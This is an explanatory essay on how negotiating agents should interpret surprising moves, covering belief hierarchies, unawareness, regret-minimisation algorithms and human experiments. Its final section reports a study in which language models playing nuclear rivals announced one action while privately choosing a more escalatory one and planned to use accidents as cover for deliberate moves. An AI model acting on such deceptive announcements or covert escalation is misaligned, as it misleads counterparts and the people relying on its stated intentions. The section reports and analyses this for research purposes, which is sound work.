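So far, A has been the one receiving the demand for 80. An agent considering whether to make such a demand has to predict how its rival will respond to a move the rival thinks impossible, and past negotiations may contain no example of such a response.

Let the two sides change places. A can now bind itself to a final demand, and B, who expects everybody to ask for 50, has to reply. If A asks for 50, it gets 50. If it binds itself to 80, it gets 80 when B accepts and nothing when B refuses. Let p be the chance that B accepts. The demand pays when

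80p > 50, that is, when p > 0.625.

### What A has to know about B

If B is a program whose code A can read, A may be able to find B's reply in the code. Otherwise, A needs a model of B with four parts.

1. What B can do after the demand. If B has another offer worth 25, it will never accept 20.
2. What B would then believe about A, and above all the probability q that A is bound.
3. How B would choose, given that belief. B now has the payoffs that A had before, so it should accept if q is at least 0.6. But a B that fixed its policy in advance may refuse whatever it believes.
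4. What B expects A to do next. The threshold of 0.6 assumes B thinks a free A would settle for 50 after a refusal.

Suppose A's rivals are of five kinds, which differ only in how they read surprises.

| How B reads the demand | Share of rivals | q | B's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip, equally likely from a bound or a free A | 30% | 0.2 | Refuse |
| A message, read by D1, from an A that would find bluffing costly | 25% | 1 | Accept |
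| A message, read by D1, from an A that could bluff for nothing | 10% | 0 | Refuse |
| Proof of a wrong model, which B replaces with "A is bound" | 20% | 1 | Accept |
| No reading, because B always refuses such demands | 15% | Irrelevant | Refuse |

Here p is 0.45, so the demand is worth 36 and A should ask for 50 instead. But suppose B thinks a free A would back down only 45% of the time. For a B in the first row, refusing is then worth 50 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 18, which is less than the 20 it gets by accepting, so it accepts. That raises p to 0.75 and the value of the demand to 60. A should now make the demand, although no rival has changed its belief about whether A is bound.

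A can't learn p from a model of average past behaviour. All five kinds of rival accept a demand for 50, so a record of 10,000 such agreements is equally likely whatever the mix of rivals. If A initially treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally probable, it would still do so after reading the record. Its average estimate would be 0.5 and it would ask for 50, but only because of its initial assumption.

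A could gather evidence by trying the demand on 100 rivals. With p at 0.45, each trial costs 14 units on average, so A would spend 1,400 units to estimate p to within about ten percentage points. But once rivals hear about the trials, the demand no longer surprises them, and A is measuring their response to a demand they already knew about.

### Beliefs about beliefs

B's forecast of A's next move depends on what B thinks A expects B to do, which depends on what B thinks A thinks B expects A to do, and so on. *Hierarchies of Conditional Beliefs and Interactive Epistemology in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 1999) shows how to describe the whole chain, including the beliefs players would hold at points in the game they never expect to reach.

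Players observe moves but not beliefs. At the first level, each player has a conditional probability system about the other's type and strategy. At the second level, each player has such a system about the other's type, strategy and entire first-level system. The third level adds the other's second-level system, and so on. The levels must agree where they overlap, so A's second-level beliefs give each of B's strategies the same probability as A's first-level beliefs do.

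Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that a list of types for each player can replace the infinite chain if each type comes with one conditional probability system about the other player's strategies and types. The table of five rivals is part of such a list, but it leaves out what each type of B thinks A believes.

One of their examples shows why A needs the conditional beliefs as well as the initial ones. A sender of one of two types can choose L, which ends the game, or R, after which a receiver replies u or d. R is a bad choice for the first type whatever the receiver does, but it is worthwhile for the second type if the reply is u. Two receivers can start with identical beliefs, both certain that the sender is of the first type and will choose L. If the sender chooses R, one receiver decides that the first type has acted irrationally and replies d, while the other decides that it is facing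 the second type and replies u. A sender of the second type should therefore choose L against the receiver who would reply d and R against the one who would reply u.

We can't always fill in every unreached point by assuming that B still thinks A is rational, still thinks A thinks the same of B, and so on. In a game that Battigalli and Siniscalchi adapt from Reny, this assumption can hold at the start and on the left branch, or at the start and on the right branch, but not at all three. If it held at all three, player 1 could foresee a favourable reply on the left and would always go left, so reaching the right branch would contradict the assumption.

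*Structured Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types* (2020) describes a class of games in which the chain stops at the second step. The players are unsure about the same hidden variable, and each can work out what the others probably believe from the public record and its own belief about that variable. The paper uses this to make the computation feasible. The shortcut would not help A much here, because its rivals have the same information but interpret it differently.

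### Learning and supposing

B learns something about A when it hears the demand for 80, whereas A only supposes that it makes the demand when considering whether to do so. Learning and supposing call for different reasoning, a contrast the philosopher Ernest Adams pointed out in 1970. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is almost certainly true, because somebody shot him, but "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim.

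Stalnaker (1996) argues in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that a player deciding what to do has to consider what its possible choices would cause, what the other players believe about those effects, and how their possible actions would change its own beliefs.

Confusing the two can lead A to make a bad demand. Suppose A does have a record of 100 demands for 80 by other negotiators at its firm, and rivals accepted 90 of them. The negotiators made these demands only when they knew the rival was desperate for a deal, as one rival in ten is. If A learns that a colleague has just demanded 80, it should expect the rival to accept. But A can't make a rival desperate by demanding 80. If A can't tell which rivals are desperate and the others always refuse, p is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the demand is worth 0.09 × 80 = 7.2.

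Battigalli and Siniscalchi guard against a related error with an independence condition, which requires a rational player's beliefs about its opponent to be separable from its beliefs about itself. A therefore doesn't change its mind about B merely because A has departed from its own plan. Reny imposed a similar condition explicitly, and Elchanan Ben-Porath implicitly.

*Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* argues in a note that when players choose independently, one player's choice can't influence a second player's, but it can still give a third player evidence about the second. For example, if the same developer built B and C, and C refuses a demand for 80, A should become more confident that B would refuse too.

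In Stalnaker's models, what B now believes conditional on the demand is what B would believe after hearing it, except for what B would then think about its own current beliefs. A can therefore represent B's reaction as B's existing disposition to believe, even if B has never thought about the demand.

### Past moves and future moves

After the demand, B needs to explain it (which type of A made it, and why) and predict what each type will do if B refuses. B can revise the explanation without changing the prediction. As in the centipede game, this makes sense after a typing error but not after a misreading that is likely to recur. In the first row of the table, q is 0.2 in both cases, but B refuses after a typing error and may accept after a misreading.

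Several theories described earlier separate explaining a rival's past moves from predicting its future ones. Under Selten's independent trembles, sequential equilibrium and Milchtaich's minimal explanations, a surprise can change which type B thinks it is facing, but B still expects each type to return to its planned strategy. Off-belief learning uses one policy to interpret the past and another to predict the future.

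Battigalli and Siniscalchi's systems don't require this separation. They assign probabilities to whole strategies, which include both the move B has seen and the moves still to come, so one can be evidence about the other. Forward induction and replacing a model of the rival after a surprise both depend on that link. The link also gives A a reason to look stubborn or erratic. A rival that treated past moves as no evidence about future ones would still expect A to back down if A were free to choose.

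### When the rival doesn't know that an option exists

B can also learn something about the game itself from a surprise. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) studies players who may not know all the moves that they or others can make. In its main example, player 1 can stop or continue. If player 1 continues, player 2 chooses "down" or "across".

| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
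|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stops | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 chooses down | 2 | 3 |
| Player 1 continues, player 2 chooses across | 0 | 2 |

Player 2 prefers down, but can't choose it without knowing it exists. If player 1 assigns probability p to player 2 being unaware of it, continuing is worth 2(1 − p) to player 1 on average, which beats the 1 from stopping only if p is below one-half. If p is higher, player 1 stops and each gets 1, even if player 2 knew about the move.

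A player can't plan for an option it has never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate strategy for every version of the game it might come to believe in, and require each strategy to be a best reply within its own version. The strategies for different versions need not be similar, so even if A knows all of B's current plans, A may not be able to predict how B will act after learning something new from A's move. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Rêgo and Halpern, 2007) extends the approach to sequential equilibrium.

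Suppose A and B are splitting 100, and A makes its demand for 80 binding by depositing a bond. B had never heard of such bonds and accepts, but next time B deposits a bond first and A has to take 20. A gets 100 over the two negotiations, the same as from two equal splits. If B also deposits its bond first in a third negotiation, A gets 120 in total, compared with 150 from three equal splits.

A player may also suspect that there are moves it doesn't know about. Halpern and Rêgo represent this suspicion with a "virtual move", followed by the player's best guess at the payoffs. They compare this to a chess program that searches a few moves ahead and then estimates how good the position is. A country that suspects its enemy of having some unknown weapon could use such a guess to decide whether to seek peace.

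It matters whether B is unaware of an option or merely thinks it won't be used. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) gives an example in which two friends choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Each wants company, but the first prefers Bach and the second Stravinsky. The second would most like to go to a Mozart concert, but could get there only in the first friend's car. If the first friend keeps the car, giving up a payoff of 2, the second can infer by forward induction that the first is going to Bach, and goes too. But if the second friend hasn't heard of the Mozart concert, and the first doesn't mention it, the second can't infer anything from the silence because they don't know the concert is an option.

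In another of their examples, a decision maker must choose policy 0 or policy 1, and an expert knows which one suits the circumstances. Each of them loses 1 if the choice is wrong, and the expert loses a further 10 for a false recommendation. The decision maker is sure that the circumstances call for policy 0, but the expert recommends policy 1.

| Decision maker's view of circumstances that call for policy 1 | Explanation of the advice | Choice |
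|---|---|---|
| Aware of them, but gave them probability zero | They have occurred | Policy 1 |
| Unaware of them | The expert acted irrationally | Policy 0 |
| Unaware, and imagines different circumstances in which the expert's interests oppose its own | The expert wants it to choose badly | Policy 0 |

Heifetz and colleagues think it implausible that a player would dismiss a newly revealed option as an accident. They expect the player to reinterpret the rival's past actions and use that to predict its future ones. The last row shows how this can go wrong when a player fills a newly discovered gap in its model with something false. Heifetz and colleagues also doubt that equilibrium is the right tool, because players whose view of the game has just changed have no established convention for how to continue.

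Unawareness also makes a game harder to summarise. In *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness*, Schipper (2023) studies the repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. With unaware players, the right version of this procedure depends on the game tree as well as the table of strategies and payoffs, because an information set also determines which trees a player knows about. An agent that stores only the table may therefore lack information it needs to predict a rival's reaction.

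### What self-play leaves undetermined

An agent could try to learn how rivals react by playing against copies of itself. A widely used method for games with hidden information is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which goes through the game many times. At each information set, it adds up how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. This total is called the action's regret, and CFR shifts its strategy towards the actions with the most regret.

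CFR multiplies these regrets by the probability that the other player's strategy leads to the point in question, as Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) explain in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. This weighting causes the weakness. Suppose the simulated opponent demands 80 once in 10,000 games, and a wrong reply loses 20 units. The mistake then lowers the average payoff by only 0.002 units per game, so there is little pressure to correct it. If the opponent stops making the demand, the pressure disappears, and the reply stays wherever earlier rounds left it.

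The result can still be a Nash equilibrium, and two training runs can reach the same agreement at 50 but reply to a demand for 80 in opposite ways. Their average scores against each other wouldn't show this difference. A neural network would extrapolate from the demands it was trained on, which may produce a sensible reply to 80, but training never tested that reply. If A uses such a program as its model of B, the predicted reaction to 80 could be mostly an artifact of training.

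### Computing a belief for every point

To determine these replies, a method has to compute beliefs at unreached points and require good play there too. Sequential equilibrium does this in principle, but its beliefs are limits of infinite sequences, which are hard for a program to check. Konicki and colleagues use a weaker definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium that Giacomo Bonanno proposed in 2011. Besides the usual requirements, it needs a ranking of all the points in the game by plausibility:

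- An action has positive probability exactly when the point it leads to is as plausible as the point before it.
- Within an information set, a player gives positive probability to the most plausible points and zero to the rest.

The ranking rules out some off-path beliefs. Suppose player 2 is expected to choose d rather than e at a point that play isn't expected to reach. If play does reach that point and player 3 can't tell which player 2 chose, player 3 must give e zero probability.

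Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, works for games with two players.

1. Start with every action equally likely, and every point in each information set equally likely.
2. At each information set, calculate what each action is worth given the current beliefs, and add up the regrets without weighting them by the chance of getting there.
3. Shift the strategy towards actions with positive regret.
4. Recalculate the beliefs. Use Bayes' rule at information sets that the new strategies reach. At the others, spread the belief evenly over the most plausible points.
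5. After many rounds, average the strategies and calculate the beliefs once more.

Konicki and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, the remaining regret at any information set is at most the range of payoffs times the number of actions, divided by the square root of the number of rounds. With a payoff range of 100 and two actions, this bound falls to 1 after 40,000 rounds.

Bargaining isn't zero-sum, so they also tested the algorithm on about 2,000 games derived from an abstract version of the card game Goofspiel. In this version, players choose actions over several rounds without seeing a chance event that affects their rewards. Total payoffs were in the tens. They recorded the largest regret at any information set in each game, then averaged these figures.

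| Rounds of PBE-CFR | Game with 4 chance outcomes | Game with 5 chance outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These regrets are tiny, though running ten times as many rounds reduced them by only 30% and 15%. The algorithm usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but less than ten times as long.

Konicki and colleagues also used it to build models of games too large to write down. Their procedure solves a small game tree estimated from a simulator, trains new strategies that do well against the solution, adds them to the tree and repeats. In the Goofspiel-like game, solving for perfect Bayesian equilibrium mostly produced better models than solving for an ordinary Nash equilibrium with CFR. In a bargaining game with private outside offers, neither was clearly better, probably because the players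 had little left to be unsure about once they had revealed whether their outside offers were high or low. In both games, the researchers judged a model by how well its Nash equilibrium did in the full game, so the comparison doesn't show which method better predicts reactions to surprises.

Other methods make the computation manageable by restricting what players can observe. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) compresses each player's information and solves the game backwards, one stage at a time. The method relies on the assumption that if one player can detect a deviation, all players can detect it at the same moment from what they observe in common. The 80–20 demand meets this condition because both sides hear it, but the condition fails if B privately discovers that the penalty in A's contract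 is a sham.

Low regret in PBE-CFR means that a reply is good given the algorithm's beliefs, which at unreached points come partly from the rule of spreading belief evenly. When A demands 80, the ranking doesn't make a bound A more plausible than a free one, so q is 0.5 whatever the prior, as it was under straight-line inertial updating. B therefore refuses. Bonanno's definition would allow any other q, and the even split also depends on how the designer draws the tree. If the tree has three kinds of bound A, say by who holds the bond, but only one kind of free A, q becomes 0.75 and B accepts.

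## What people infer from unexpected moves

An agent that binds itself to a demand for 80 has to guess how its rival will interpret the surprise. If the rival is a person, experiments can replace some of the guesswork. They also provide evidence on whether a surprising move helps predict what the same player will do next, a point on which the theories disagree. If trembles are independent, as Selten assumed, it doesn't. Binmore thought the answer depends on what causes mistakes, which researchers can measure.

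### Whether one mistake predicts another

In most games, it is hard to test what people infer from an unexpected move. Someone who continues in the centipede game, for example, may have made a mistake, may be generous, or may be trying to look generous. Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler (2026), in *Off-Path Beliefs*, avoided this problem by using a task with no second player. They recruited 225 people in the United Kingdom, who each made choices online between sums of money for themselves in 36 rounds. The researchers then paid out the sum chosen in one random round.

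In nine of the rounds, participants saw a box containing two balls, each marked with an amount, and picked one. The smaller amount was £0.45, £0.95 or £1.35, and the larger one was £0.10, £0.60 or £1.20 more. In the other 27 rounds, they first chose one of two boxes and then picked a ball from it. One box might hold £1.45 and £1.35, and the other £1.05 and £0.95. Anyone who chooses the second box can no longer get £1.45, so that choice is the off-path move.

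Neither fairness nor reputation can explain such a choice, because it affects nobody else's payoff and there is no opponent to impress. The same pair of balls could also appear alone, after a good choice of box or after a bad one. The researchers could therefore compare decisions that differed only in what the person had just done.

Participants took the smaller amount in 2.37% of the single-box rounds, and they chose the worse box 5.73% of the time. After choosing the worse box, they took the smaller amount about 10 percentage points more often than in the single-box rounds, or roughly one time in eight. This increase was larger when the first mistake lost them more money, rising from close to zero when the best amounts in the two boxes barely differed to about 23 points when they gave up £1 by choosing the worse box.

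These estimates are based on few events. Participants chose the worse box about 340 times in all, and only about 43 of those choices led to a second mistake. Allowing for sampling error, the average increase could be from 5 to 16 points.

The increase comes mainly from differences between people. Most participants never took a smaller amount. Those who did so more often in the single-box rounds also chose the worse box more often (a correlation of 0.64) and made more mistakes afterwards (0.71). Each person's slips could still be independent of one another, as Selten assumed. But if an observer doesn't know how error-prone someone is, the first slip is some evidence of it, so an agent facing an unfamiliar rival should side with Binmore and expect more mistakes after seeing one.

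Revising an estimate doesn't always change what the agent should do. In the short centipede game, A gains by continuing only if B's chance of continuing again is above one-third. If B were as error-prone as these participants were after an average first mistake, A should raise its estimate of that chance from about 2% to 13%, but it should still stop.

Even in a task this simple, some of the surprising moves may have been deliberate. People chose the worse box more often when its smaller amount exceeded the better box's smaller amount. Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that these people were protecting themselves against a later mistake of their own. The precaution would make sense only for somebody who expected to pick the wrong ball more than one time in six, but in single-box rounds people picked the wrong ball at most 4.44% of the time for any pair of amounts.

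### What observers learn from a mistake

A second group of 225 people predicted the first group's choices, and more accurate predictions gave them a better chance of a £3 bonus. For each two-box round, they stated how likely the other person was to choose each box. They then stated how likely each ball was, supposing the person had chosen a given box.

| | What people did | What observers predicted |
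|---|---|---|
| Took the smaller amount from a single box | 2.4% | 14.2% |
| Chose the worse box | 5.7% | 17.0% |
| Average increase in mistakes after choosing the worse box | 10.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Increase if that choice gave up £1 | 22.8 points | 5.2 points |

Observers expected far too many mistakes and exaggerated how much the mistake rate depends on the money at stake, but they underestimated how much a bad choice of box reveals about the next choice. Gonçalves and colleagues measured this shortfall by comparing the observers' beliefs with the first group's actual choices. They expressed both as logarithms of odds, a scale on which Bayes' rule adds the weight of the evidence to the prior. On average, observers added only about one-ninth (0.107) of the weight they should have.

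A shortfall of that size would change A's response to the 80–20 demand. Suppose bound rivals are twelve times as likely as free ones to ask for 80. Bayes' rule then raises q from 0.2 to 0.75, and A should accept. If A used only one-ninth of the evidence, q would rise to about 0.25, and A would refuse. We don't know whether people discount a final demand as heavily as a badly chosen box, but a negotiator who relies on a single surprising move may fail to change a person's mind.

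Of the 225 observers, 29 always gave the worse box no chance of being chosen. Gonçalves and colleagues call them "perfection believers". When these people supposed that somebody had chosen the worse box, their average prediction of mistakes was 0.1 points lower than in the single-box rounds, which is indistinguishable from no change. Observers who had given the worse box an average chance of 5% to 10% raised their predictions by 4.5 points, and those who had given it 20% to 30% raised them by 7.8.

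The perfection believers reasoned much as the theory of trembles recommends, and their predictions after an off-path move were wrong. The other observers also often gave the worse box no chance of being chosen, as did 36% of all predictions about the boxes. But the question was hypothetical, and the observers never saw a real person choose the worse box. People may react differently when they learn that an event they thought impossible has happened than when they only suppose it. Some observers may also have typed 0 to mean "hardly ever", or out of haste. Those who took longer tended to expect more mistakes.

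### Whether receivers reason about motives

Choosing a box sends no message, so the experiment can't show whether people ask what a rival hoped to gain, but signalling games can. Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt ran early tests of the intuitive criterion on games like Beer–Quiche. Both types of sender order the same breakfast in each of that game's equilibria, but in the experiments senders' choices depended on their type.

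Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, tested a series of criteria. In each round, a sender learned which of two equally likely types it was and chose one of three messages. The receiver saw the message but not the type, and chose one of three replies. Players changed partners at random after every round and played each game for ten rounds. The participants in the 13 sessions were students at three American universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and they earned about $20 on average.

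Six of the games had two equilibria, only one of which passed a given test. The results for four of these games in the last five rounds were as follows.

| Test that separates the two equilibria | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity, which resembles D1 | 37% | 32% | 31% |

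The results seem to favour forward induction only up to a point. In two further games with even stricter tests, the equilibrium that passed accounted for only 20% of outcomes in one and 56% in the other. Banks and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the game. For instance, both equilibria in the divinity game pass the intuitive criterion, yet together they account for only 53% of outcomes.

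The success of the intuitive criterion is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a receiver could behave correctly without thinking about the sender's motives. In the equilibrium that fails the criterion, type 1 earns 3 and type 2 earns 2. Switching to a different message could give type 2 as much as 3, but type 1 at most 2, so the criterion attributes that message to type 2. Receivers of the message gave the reply that suits this belief in 63 of 65 cases. But the same reply is also best for a receiver who still considers the types equally likely, since it is then worth 2 on average, while the other replies are worth 1.5 and 1.

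In the universal divinity game, the corresponding message calls for one reply if either type might have sent it and another if it proves the sender is the more eager type. Thirty-one of 40 receivers replied as though either type might have sent it.

By then, the message was not a surprise in either game. More than half of all senders were using it, so receivers could rely on experience. In the intuitive criterion game, 45 of the 65 senders who chose the message (69%) were of type 2, well short of the certainty that the criterion requires after an unexpected message.

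### How learning shapes the answer

People may still learn to reason in line with the criteria. When Banks and colleagues extended the intuitive criterion game to 20 rounds in one session, the share of outcomes that met the criterion rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 93% in the next five and 100% after that. In a similar session with the universal divinity game, the share started at 27% and ended at 23%.

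Whether players learn to reach the equilibrium that passes the stricter test depends on what happens early on. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, varied the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria, and players adjusted differently. They more often reached the equilibrium that passes the test under some payoffs, and reached the one that fails it under others.

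The 80–20 demand shows how early beliefs could do this. In the costly-bluff variant, suppose free rivals are more reckless in the first few rounds and make most of the demands for 80. A learns to refuse, the demands stop, and A keeps believing that anyone who asks for 80 is free. D1 requires the opposite belief, but A cannot learn it without new demands. If bound rivals had experimented first, A would have learned to accept.

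In theory, receivers should come to hold the intuitive belief in the long run, because senders try unusual messages while they are learning. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) shows that patient senders who might gain from an unusual message will try it far more often than senders who can only lose by it, so receivers come to associate it with those who might gain. But even senders who can only lose may try the message at the start. The result also assumes that receivers' replies to the usual messages are strictly better than any alternative. Ten or twenty rounds in a laboratory may be too few for this process to finish.

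To correct a mistaken belief, a player also needs experience of the relevant cases. In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, senders chose between "In" and "Out". Some drew a new type every round, while others kept one type throughout and received feedback only about that type. Theory predicts that mistaken beliefs can keep some senders playing Out indefinitely when types are fixed, but not when they change, and the results supported this. A company's negotiating agent that always represents the same kind of client is like a sender with a fixed type.

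Experience also mattered in *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, which let firms with private information about their value burn money before investors bid for their shares. Investors based their bids mainly on what earlier firms had done, which suggests that they were tracking past behaviour more than working out motives. The first step of the intuitive criterion often predicted badly when another equilibrium was better for everybody, as in Stiglitz's objection to the criterion, where all workers are better off if nobody studies.

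Groups don't necessarily do better than individuals. *Violations of the Intuitive Criteria in Team Play* (Cooper and Kagel, 2003) describes teams that violated the intuitive criterion.

### Giving up an alternative

Forward induction makes a simpler prediction when a player turns down a safe payoff. In the game described earlier, B gives up a sure 2 by staying. B can then earn 3 from X but at most 1 from Y, so A should conclude that B intends to choose X.

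*Forward induction and entry deterrence* (Brandts, Cabrales and Charness, 2007) reviews experiments of this kind. Russell Cooper and colleagues found in 1993 that people responded as predicted when the safe payoff was better than anything the less favoured option could offer. But a safe payoff too low to meet that condition affected play in the same way. If B could leave with only 0.5, for example, it would be sensible for B to stay and choose Y, so A couldn't infer that B means to choose X. Since people reacted anyway, something other than forward induction must have influenced them, perhaps the mere fact that B had a choice first.

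Other results give mixed support for forward induction. When players had to bid at auction for the right to play a coordination game, they paid a price that made sense only if they expected the best equilibrium, and then they reached it. In 1995, Brandts and Holt found support for forward induction in a very simple game, but not in two harder ones. Dieter Balkenborg reported in 1998 that fewer than 20% of outcomes fitted forward induction in a game where it conflicts with backward induction.

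Brandts and colleagues then ran an experiment that is closer to a commitment race. An established firm and a possible entrant decide at the same time whether to serve a market. A firm gets 120 if it serves the market alone, 60 if it stays out, and nothing if both serve it. Before deciding, a firm can prepay half the cost of production. If it prepays and then stays out, it gets only 30, so its rival should infer from the prepayment that it means to serve the market.

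In one version, only the established firm could pay in advance. In the other, the entrant could also pay, after seeing what the established firm had done. Forward induction predicts that the entrant will then take the market. Its payment would be pointless unless it planned to enter, whereas the established firm may have paid in the mistaken belief that the entrant would stay out.

The 108 participants, students in Barcelona, each played one version for 25 rounds. In the version where both firms could pay, the established firm ended up alone in the market three times as often as the entrant, the reverse of the prediction. When only the established firm could pay, it usually got the market even if it hadn't paid. Brandts and colleagues think many players believed that whoever moves first is entitled to the market. They also show that this pattern can persist no matter how long players have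 to learn.

Advance payments significantly affected who went in, so players didn't ignore them. But players combined what the payment implied with a convention that isn't part of the payoffs. When an agent announces 80 to a person, the person may likewise follow a convention, such as equal division, that the agent's model of their payoffs leaves out.

### Events that nobody had foreseen

In all the experiments so far, the participants knew every possible move. In *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2024) examined how people revise their beliefs after something they had not foreseen. They compared these revisions with "reverse Bayesianism" (Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, 2013), the rule mentioned earlier that keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged.

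Suppose A thinks that a rival is bound with probability 0.2 and free with probability 0.8, and then discovers that some rivals deposit bonds. If A decides that one rival in ten is of this new kind, the rule lowers the other two probabilities to 0.18 and 0.72, so free rivals are still four times as common as rivals bound in the familiar way. The rule is more useful for A's next negotiation than for the present one, since A already knows that the current rival has deposited a bond.

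Participants didn't systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new situation still contained elements of the old one, which favours extending a model after a surprise. When a change of regime was possible, they eventually gave up their old model and adopted a completely different view, which favours replacing the model, as in Ortoleva's hypothesis testing. The appropriate response depends on whether the old regularities are likely to have survived. A new kind of bond would probably leave A's other knowledge of its rivals intact. But if A learned that a different company had taken over all its rivals' negotiating software, the old frequencies might be useless.

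Replacing a model also means choosing a new one. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) gave participants two models that might have generated a signal, the odds of each, and the correct prediction under each. Participants only had to combine the two predictions, but the most common approach was to adopt the better-fitting model and ignore the other.

The table shows the main approaches applied to two of A's earlier models, which start with equal weights. The models are a bound rival that demands 80 with 50% probability and a bluffer that does so with 40% probability.

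| How people combined two models | Share of reported beliefs | A's q after the demand | A's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used only the better-fitting model | About one-third | 1 | Accept |
| Kept the initial weights | 18% | 0.50 | Refuse |
| Used only the worse-fitting model | 12% | 0 | Refuse |
| Reweighted both by Bayes' rule | 8% | 0.56 | Refuse |

More than 40% of participants used the same approach in all seven tasks. The preference for the better-fitting model also persisted when Aina and Schneider withheld the odds, and when they added a third model whose prediction was the Bayesian answer. This preference could make people easy to manipulate. In half of the cases, two different signals from the same pair of models moved a participant's belief in the same direction. A rival could exploit this by supplying a suitable story for each possible move.

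The participants in this experiment were guessing about balls and urns, not negotiating, and the surprise was mild because both models allowed for the signal. Still, the results suggest that a model of a human rival should include the possibility that they will jump to whichever explanation fits best. The results don't suggest that an agent should do the same. The researchers drew the true model at random with known odds, so the Bayesian answer was correct, and 92% of the reported beliefs departed from it.

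## What language-model agents infer from unexpected moves

Many AI agents that negotiate are language models, so their response to a demand for 80 depends on what such models infer from surprising moves. Two experiments described earlier provide only indirect evidence, because Kang's agents chose from a list of hypotheses that already included the right one and the surrogate-goal experiment had no real opponent. Other studies provide more direct evidence because they recorded what models believed about an opponent, what they expected it to do and how they replied. Developers have since replaced all the models whose play these studies tested, including the newest, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the results may not hold for current agents.

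### Accidents and surprises in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. More aggressive actions usually gained territory, and a model that gained enough territory won the game. On every turn, both models went through the same steps before either saw the other's move.

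1. They assessed the situation, including how far they could trust the opponent's announcements.
2. They forecast the opponent's next action and rated their confidence as high, medium or low.
3. They announced an action.
4. They privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one.

The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions.

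The simulation also produced accidents, which worked much like Selten's trembles. When a model chose an action of 125 points or more, the level at which nuclear threats begin, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the model that had the accident learned of it, so the opponent couldn't tell the result from a deliberate choice. The model could choose whether to admit the accident in its public statement. Accidents occurred in 86% of games.

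In their private notes, some models planned to take advantage of how accidents looked to their opponents. After its own accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. Claude wrote that an accident could provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, and Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it took more risks than it really did. In another game, though, Claude worried that an accident had revealed how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose. The notes don't show that the plans worked, but they do show that a rival may not return to normal after a slip. Even if the slip was pure chance, the rival may change its plans because of how it looked.

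GPT-5.2 made the opposite error when it took deliberate moves for mistakes. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but once it had passed 200 points, 60–70% of its actions went beyond what it had announced. In one game, which it lost badly, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", reasoning that Claude either misjudged how its choices would look or couldn't control them. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto Claude. GPT-5.2 didn't always make this mistake. On turn 19 of a game with a similar scenario, it wrote that Claude would skip steps whenever that suited Claude.

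The size of a surprise can help distinguish the two explanations. Late in one game, Claude announced an action worth 175 points and carried out one worth 850, six steps higher. An accident adds at most three steps, so an opponent that knew this rule could have inferred that an accident alone didn't explain the jump.

### A record of restraint

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Its average action rose from 78 points to 200. In a 20-turn game against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns before striking.

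| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What GPT-5.2 chose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| 18 | 350 | 80 | 80 |
| 19 | 725 | 725 | 1,000, through an accident |

Gemini had forecast an all-out conventional attack (100 points), so it would have been wrong by 625 points even without the accident. In another game, Gemini expected 350, GPT-5.2 chose 950, and an accident raised that to 1,000. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war itself. Claude made a similar error on turn 11 of a 12-turn game it was close to winning. It forecast a nuclear test (250 points), but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850 points) and won.

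Eighteen quiet turns, like A's record of 10,000 agreements at 50, were a poor guide to what would come next. A rival that always holds back leaves the same record as one that holds back until a deadline makes defeat certain. An agent that forecasts from the record alone becomes more confident as the deadline approaches, just when the two kinds of rival begin to behave differently.

Payne doesn't claim that GPT-5.2 planned the deception from the start. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes from those without, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The sample of 21 games is also small.

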